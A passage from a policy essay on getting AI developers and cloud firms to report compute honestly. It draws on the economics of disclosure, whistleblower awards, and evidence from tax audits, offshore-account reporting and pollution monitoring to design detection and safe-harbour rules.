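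Even a company with nothing to hide can lose money by reporting. If a check on a declared site has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly leading to a $50 million sanction, and companies that don't report are never checked, an honest report costs $1 million on average. Reducing false alarms would therefore encourage more companies to report.

Where disclosure is voluntary, a company that publishes a wrong figure may face penalties, while one that stays silent faces no legal risk. Stricter checks will therefore discourage some companies from disclosing. This isn't entirely a loss, because some of them would have published false figures.

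### Choosing not to know

A company may also avoid learning something it would have to report. A developer close to New York's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, for example, might never add up the compute it used for fine-tuning. A cloud company might not ask who owns a profitable customer.

Suppose a cloud company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it may not serve a particular customer without a licence. A proper check costs $100,000, and if it confirms the suspicion, the company must give up a contract worth $30 million. Checking therefore costs the company $3.1 million on average ($0.1 million + 0.1 × $30 million). If the law punishes only companies that knowingly serve such customers, the company can avoid this cost without risking a penalty by not checking.

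Strict liability, under which ignorance is no defence, changes the calculation. If the authority detects forbidden customers with a probability of 0.3, cancels the contract and imposes a $100 million penalty, not asking has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.3 × $130 million = $3.9 million, so the company does better to ask. The suspended Affiliates Rule takes this approach to ownership, and the red flags in the remote-access rule give chip sellers a similar reason to ask.

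When companies deliberately avoid measuring their figures, they also make it easier for companies that know their own figures are bad to hide among them. In Dye's model, if the share of informed companies falls from 90 to 50 per cent, the threshold below which informed companies stay silent rises from 0.24 to 0.41.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish someone who meets certain conditions. An authority could promise not to use a company's report of a cluster as evidence of other violations, or to waive the fine for problems the company finds in its own records and corrects. In the resale example, full protection for what the company admits would reduce its risk after reporting from 0.2 to zero and raise the average gain from reporting from $5 million to $15 million. Tax authorities have offered similar terms in amnesties for offshore accounts.

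Protecting a company's internal reviews also gives it less reason to remain ignorant, since looking for violations no longer creates evidence against it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's advice to report past breaches of its 2023 chip controls would probably bring in more reports if companies knew in advance how the bureau would use them. However, an authority has to limit what a safe harbour covers. If companies could escape penalties for serious violations by mentioning them in a routine filing, they could break the rules deliberately.

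The reporting deadline matters for the same reason. Suppose a company can report without a fine until the authority formally accuses it, and that it learns of four out of five investigations before the accusation. It can then stay silent and report only when it hears of an investigation. Its chance of paying the $50 million fine falls from 0.2 to 0.04, and its expected fine from $10 million to $2 million. The authority can prevent this by waiving the fine only for reports that arrive before it has any information about the violation.

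### Awards for whistleblowers

Employees can make silence riskier for a company because they often know what it is hiding. If 30 people know about an undeclared cluster and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45 per cent. An award that doubled each person's chance would raise this to 71 per cent. If only five people knew, the same award would raise the chance from 10 to 18 per cent.

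In the United States, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay such awards for reports of export violations. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, someone whose original information leads to successful enforcement could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have 120 days to set up a secure portal for reports. It would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. Employers could not dismiss or harass employees who lawfully report a violation.

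Foreign citizens would be eligible for an award, according to the office of Rep. Kean, the House sponsor. This matters because many people who handle diverted chips work outside the United States. The House version pays an award only if the collected fine exceeds $1 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

A $50 million fine would bring an award of $5 million to $15 million. Suppose an employee expects to lose $3 million in future earnings by reporting, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the government will collect the fine. The expected award is between $1 million and $3 million, so even the highest rate would only just cover the loss. For such an employee, protection against dismissal could matter as much as the award. The award also depends on how much the government can collect. If a front company had only $2 million in the bank, the award would be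 at most $600,000, even if the chips were worth far more.

Awards may lead companies to tell fewer employees about a hidden cluster, although this would make the cluster harder to run. An employee might also delay reporting a violation until it grows, in the hope of a larger fine. Many weak tips could overwhelm the bureau, which would have to decide quickly which ones are credible. The Act would do nothing about clusters of lawfully bought chips, since an owner who keeps quiet about one breaks no export rule.

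The Senate passed the bill unanimously, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), published on 22 May 2026. The vote tracker wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* dates the vote to 20 May and lists the bill as "held at the desk" in the House, which means the House has received it but not sent it to a committee. A separate House version came out of committee in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. In early December, Eastland named three other chip bills that congressional leaders had agreed to add to the annual defence bill. This one was not among them, but it could still be in the final text. If it isn't, and the House doesn't pass it separately before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

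Until then, people who know about smuggled chips have to rely on more general programmes. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* lists two. The Justice Department's pilot programme can pay awards to corporate whistleblowers, including those who report export violations. The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf, but it covers fraud involving federal money, such as tariff evasion, so it would rarely apply to an undeclared cluster.

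## What happened to reporting elsewhere when detection became likelier

The deterrence condition predicts that more people report honestly as detection becomes more likely. Economists have tested this on taxpayers, importers and polluters. A simple comparison of people audited often with those audited rarely can mislead, because authorities tend to audit those they already suspect. Telle (2012) stresses this problem in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, and the best studies avoid it by randomly choosing who faces extra scrutiny.

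### Income that someone else also reports

The most useful study for AI compute is *Unwilling or unable to cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), which analysed a Danish experiment with a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

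The first round of audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had also reported to the authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most income in Denmark. The threat letters and earlier audits had significant effects on self-reported income, but none on income that third parties had reported.

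The deterrence condition can explain this pattern. Suppose a person caught hiding income has to pay the tax plus a fine of the same size, so that hiding is profitable only if the chance of detection is below 50 per cent. If an employer has reported the income, a computer can compare the employer's figure with the person's tax return, and the chance may be 95 per cent. For cash from a customer, it may be 5 per cent. A letter saying that the person will definitely be audited raises both chances to 100 per cent, but it makes a difference only to whether hiding the cash is profitable.

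Kleven and colleagues also used jumps in the tax schedule to test whether people evade more when they have more to gain. Higher marginal tax rates did increase evasion of self-reported income, but the effect was small compared with legal avoidance. By analogy, a company just above a compute threshold may be more likely to lawfully rearrange its sites than to lie about them.

People were not randomly assigned to earn wages or run a cash business, so part of the reporting gap between the two kinds of income may reflect differences between the people. But auditors probably miss more cash income than wages, which would make the true gap wider than the measured one.

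### When a warning lowers the reported figure

The Danish letters warned of a 50 or 100 per cent chance of an audit, far above the usual rate. Telle finds their effects surprisingly small for such a large increase. An audit the year before raised reported income by only about 1 per cent.

In an earlier experiment in Minnesota, 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers received a letter in 1995 saying that the returns they were about to file would be "closely examined". *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian, 2001) compared them with taxpayers who received no such letter. On average, low- and middle-income recipients increased their tax payments from the previous year by more than the comparison group did. The effect was much stronger for those with more opportunity to evade. Among people who had no self-employment or farm income and didn't pay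 tax in advance instalments, it was not statistically significant. This pattern fits the Danish findings well.

High earners who received the letter, however, reported sharply less tax than those who didn't. In an earlier version of the study, *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998) suggest that such taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation. If the rules are vague enough that a taxpayer could defend any figure between $100,000 and $140,000, the taxpayer might report $120,000 without a letter, to avoid attracting an audit. Once an audit seems certain, the taxpayer no longer has that reason to report more, and $100,000 is a better opening offer.

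This explanation is plausible, but the authors proposed it after seeing a result that surprised them. The high earners were also only part of a fairly small sample. Telle cites several studies for very small or even negative effects of a higher audit probability, including the state's own report on the experiment, *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996).

### Self-audits and inspections in Norway

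Telle's own study is about companies. In 2007 the Norwegian environmental agency began to enforce rules on hazardous substances in imported goods such as toys and electronics, which it had hardly checked before. It used customs records to list about 2,000 firms that imported such goods from Asia. With Telle's help, the agency chose at random which firms to warn by letter and which to audit. It also chose at random whether an official visited an audited firm to fill in a form or the firm filled in the same form and mailed it back. By 2010 it had completed 114 visits and 420 self-audits. The firms didn't know they were in an experiment.

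| Group | Violation found | Comparison group | Violation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 30% | Visit by an official | 54% |
| Audited the year before | 26% | Not audited the year before | 41% |
| Warned by letter | 41% | Not warned | 33% |

Because the agency assigned the type of audit at random, both groups should have had about the same share of violators. The self-audits therefore missed 24 of every 54 violators, or 44 per cent. (The visits detected violations in 80 per cent more firms than the self-audits did. Telle mistakenly writes that the self-audits detected them in 80 per cent fewer.) Some firms may have been ignorant of the rules rather than dishonest. Officials on a short visit will also have missed some violations, so the true shortfall may be larger. The self-audits are the closest thing in these studies to a developer's own statement about its cluster, and the firms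 completed them knowing that the agency would read every form.

The share of firms with a violation was 28 percentage points lower the year after an audit visit and 12 points lower the year after a self-audit. Firms may have expected closer attention after an audit, or learned what the rules required. But most of the later checks were self-audits, and a firm that has filled in the form before may just know which answers cause trouble. Telle still finds a drop of 13 points after adjusting for the type of the later audit, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

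The warning letter had no measurable benefit. Warned firms had more violations than the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and it shrank to 2 points once Telle allowed for the year and the type of firm. Given the margin of error, the letter could still have reduced violations by up to about 10 points.

Telle suspects that the agency's leniency explains the weak response. The agency normally began with a warning and penalised only firms that then failed to cooperate, although the maximum criminal penalty was 15 years in prison. A firm that expects a second chance loses little by waiting until an official finds the problem. The agency had raised the chance of finding a violation, but the chance of a sanction stayed close to zero. New York would create the same incentive if its penalty of $1,000 a day began only when officials pointed out an error.

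The letter also promised more audits without saying how many, and in an average year the agency audited about 9 per cent of the listed firms and visited only about 2 per cent. A letter that announced a high audit rate and a guaranteed fine might have worked better. The experiment is small, covers one set of rules in one country, and has no record of how serious the violations were. It also leaves out smugglers, who don't appear in customs records, so it can't show how firms outside the system would respond.

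### Foreign accounts that owners had not declared

An undeclared foreign bank account is like an undeclared cluster in that the authority starts with no report to check. In *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2020) used individual tax records to measure how taxpayers responded to a US campaign against such accounts, which the Internal Revenue Service began in 2008, as Johannesen and colleagues note in an earlier manuscript.

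The campaign caused an estimated 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth about $100 billion, an average of $2 million per person. Many of the accounts were in tax havens. The disclosures raised reported capital income by $2 billion to $4 billion a year and tax revenue by $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a year, or $12,000 to $24,000 in tax per person.

Most of these people began reporting their accounts without admitting that they had broken the rules before, rather than using the government's voluntary disclosure programmes. Suppose a programme charges $400,000 to settle past violations on a $2 million account. Someone who quietly adds the account to the next tax return instead faces, say, a 5 per cent chance that officials will look into earlier years and impose a $1 million penalty. That costs $50,000 on average, so the programme would have to charge much less to be attractive.

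Companies could do the same with clusters. If a developer's declared fleet grew from 60,000 to 100,000 H100s in a year when sellers reported only 15,000 deliveries to it, the other 25,000 might be chips it had left out of earlier reports. An authority that investigated every such jump would discover past violations, but it would also discourage other companies from correcting their reports.

The US campaign affected all owners of foreign accounts, so there was no randomly chosen control group. The estimates therefore depend on assumptions about what these people would have reported without the campaign. Tax records also can't show how many accounts remained hidden, so we know that 50,000 people responded but not the response rate.

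### What happened when banks began to report

Under the Common Reporting Standard, governments later required banks and other financial institutions to identify accounts held by residents of other countries and report them automatically to the local tax authority, which passes the information to the owner's country. More than 100 countries and territories have used the system since 2017, according to *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* (2025). Offshore financial wealth is equivalent to about 7 per cent of the world's annual output, and before the reforms its owners failed to report more than 90 per cent of it, according to the EU Tax Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026).

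Casi, Spengel and Stage (2018) examined bank deposits from late 2014 to the third quarter of 2017 and estimated that the standard reduced cross-border deposits in tax havens by 11.9 per cent. The EU Tax Observatory's *Tax Evasion and Inequality*, which summarises what appears to be the same study, gives 11.5 per cent. It says the researchers compared these deposits with deposits outside the havens, which the standard should not have reduced. In *Hidden Treasures*, Beer, Coelho and Leduc (2019) used data for 1995 to 2018 from 39 reporting countries on deposits in more than 200 places. They estimated that automatic exchange reduced foreign-owned offshore deposits by 25 per cent on average. Older agreements, under which one country had to ask another for information, had a much smaller effect.

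A fall in deposits is an imperfect measure of honest reporting. An owner can declare an account and leave the money where it is, so that reporting improves but deposits don't change, or move the money elsewhere and still not report it. Casi, Spengel and Stage found signs of such a move to the United States, which had not joined the reporting standard even though the standard was modelled on an American law.

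*Lost in Information* (Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues, 2024) uses detailed records of bank transfers to Norway and finds that people brought back significantly more money from tax havens after the standard came into use. The paper also compares how seriously countries enforce the standard, because an international promise to report has little effect if governments never check whether their own banks comply.

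According to CIJ News' *Common reporting standard helps curb tax evasion* (2025), a study from the German research institute DIW found that the standard led to more detection of undeclared wealth, but that the true owners of assets held through companies are still hard to identify. A bank can report an account accurately while naming only a shell company as its holder. Researchers have easily ordered such companies by email, so the same problem is likely in cloud companies' customer files.

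### Pollution on the days without a measurement

Reporting can also become misleading when the people being monitored know the schedule. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air quality monitors take a reading only once every six days, on dates known in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data, which also cover the other days, and found significantly worse air on days without a reading.

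The difference came from short-term reductions on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and a city risked breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the places with the largest gaps tend to have a lot of wood product manufacturing and mining.

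Even a small reduction in pollution on the days it is measured can make a city's official average misleading. If pollution is measured only every sixth day, and the level is 90 on that day and 100 on the other five, the official average is 90 but the true average is 98.3. With a legal limit of 95, the city complies on paper without anyone falsifying a reading.

A developer could treat a published schedule of power readings in the same way. It would save its training run before each reading, serve customers' requests while the meter was on, and then resume training. With readings on one day in six, a run that needs 146 days of computing would take 175 days, a modest delay for avoiding detection altogether. Random or continuous readings would prevent this.

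Operators may also interfere with their monitors. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether pollution monitors stopped working at convenient times. One monitor in Jersey City, which people suspected had been shut down deliberately, took 33 per cent fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. The timing is only statistical evidence of interference, since monitors can fail for innocent reasons. But if a regulator ignores missing readings, operators have a reason to let more go missing, and the same would be true of a power meter or network recorder at a data centre.

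### Who could report on compute

The Danish result suggests that an authority should look for records about a cluster that someone other than the developer already keeps, though such records exist for only some facts.

| Fact about the cluster | Who else could report it | What might keep them silent |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Chip sellers and server makers | Fear of losing a large customer |
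| Electricity used | The utility | Confidentiality terms in the supply contract |
| Main tenant and rented capacity | The cloud company | Rent, and sometimes a stake in the tenant |
| Customer who may choose the workload | Only that customer | The same motives as the developer's |
| Calculation used in a training run | Usually nobody | |

If AI companies behave like Danish taxpayers, they should report their chip numbers fairly accurately once sellers have to report deliveries. The monthly reports that suppliers must now file for some sales to five countries are a start. Large chip purchases are in one way even easier to check than wages, because they involve billions of dollars, bank transfers and several manufacturers. Claims about who directs the work and how much training took place are more like cash income, which is harder to check. An authority would gain more from randomly auditing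 those claims than from recounting chips that sellers have already reported.

A report from a third party helps only if that party is independent. Google trains models on chips that it designs and runs itself, so for much of its computing hardware, the authority has no outside seller or cloud company to ask and would have to ask the chip's manufacturer and the memory makers instead. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so a cloud company may lose both revenue and the value of its investment if a report harms its customer.

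Even a third party assigned by the authority may come under pressure. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, studies firms assigned to operate air pollution monitors in Chinese cities, and the contracts those cities gave them for other work. It finds a clear drop in air pollution around the time a city signed such a contract. The timing suggests that a watched party can win over its monitor even when, unlike the plants in Gujarat, it does not pay for the monitoring. A rule on compute reporting should therefore cover a reporter's other business with the developer.

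### Where the comparison is weak

Frontier developers are fewer and larger than the people in these studies, and their motives differ. They are also well advised, and their closest match in the data is the high earners in Minnesota who reported less when they expected an audit. Developers could likewise start with a low figure in their compute reports wherever a definition is open to argument, as the number format was in the 2023 US order. A company near that order's threshold might have reported to be safe if it expected no audit, but its lawyers might have advised starting from the lower figure if it expected a long argument with officials anyway. Precise definitions would leave less to negotiate.

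The studies also measure average responses. A treasury recovers most of its money if an audit threat persuades 95 of 100 taxpayers to report honestly, but if 19 of 20 developers disclose under a similar threat, the last one may still be hiding the only training run the rule was meant to catch. That developer probably expects an unusually large gain from hiding it, and so is the least likely to respond like the average.

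The comparison weakens further when a state is hiding the compute. Danish employers report wages because the state requires it and punishes false reports. A state that wants to hide a cluster can order its utilities, cloud companies and chip makers to stay silent or report false figures, which removes the third-party reporting that the Danish result depends on. Foreign suppliers could still report their deliveries, but a country that makes its own chips would need little from them.

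Movement abroad, however, seems likely to happen with compute too. Account holders appear to have moved money to a large country outside the reporting system, and developers can rent chips across borders more easily than they can ship them. The American remote-access rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a drop in reported use at foreign sites could mean that Chinese-owned customers had moved to American sites.

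### No measurement yet on AI developers

No published study appears to have measured whether a higher chance of detection changes what AI developers report about their compute. Researchers have had little opportunity to do so, because most of the relevant rules are a few months old or not yet in force.

A randomised experiment on frontier developers alone would also be too small, since the latest transparency index scored only 13 AI companies. Researchers would need about 150 companies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in violations from 41 to 26 per cent, the size of the effect in Norway. They would need about 35 in each group even to detect the larger effect of an official's visit.

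There are enough chip resellers and large data centres for such an experiment. The Bureau of Industry and Security could, for example, announce inspections to a random half of the foreign data centres that receive American chips, and later count the chips at a random sample of sites in both halves. Officials would have to count the chips themselves, because firms can leave a lot out of their own forms, as the Norwegian self-audits show. Officials could use the result to decide how often to inspect such sites, but they would learn little from it about frontier developers.
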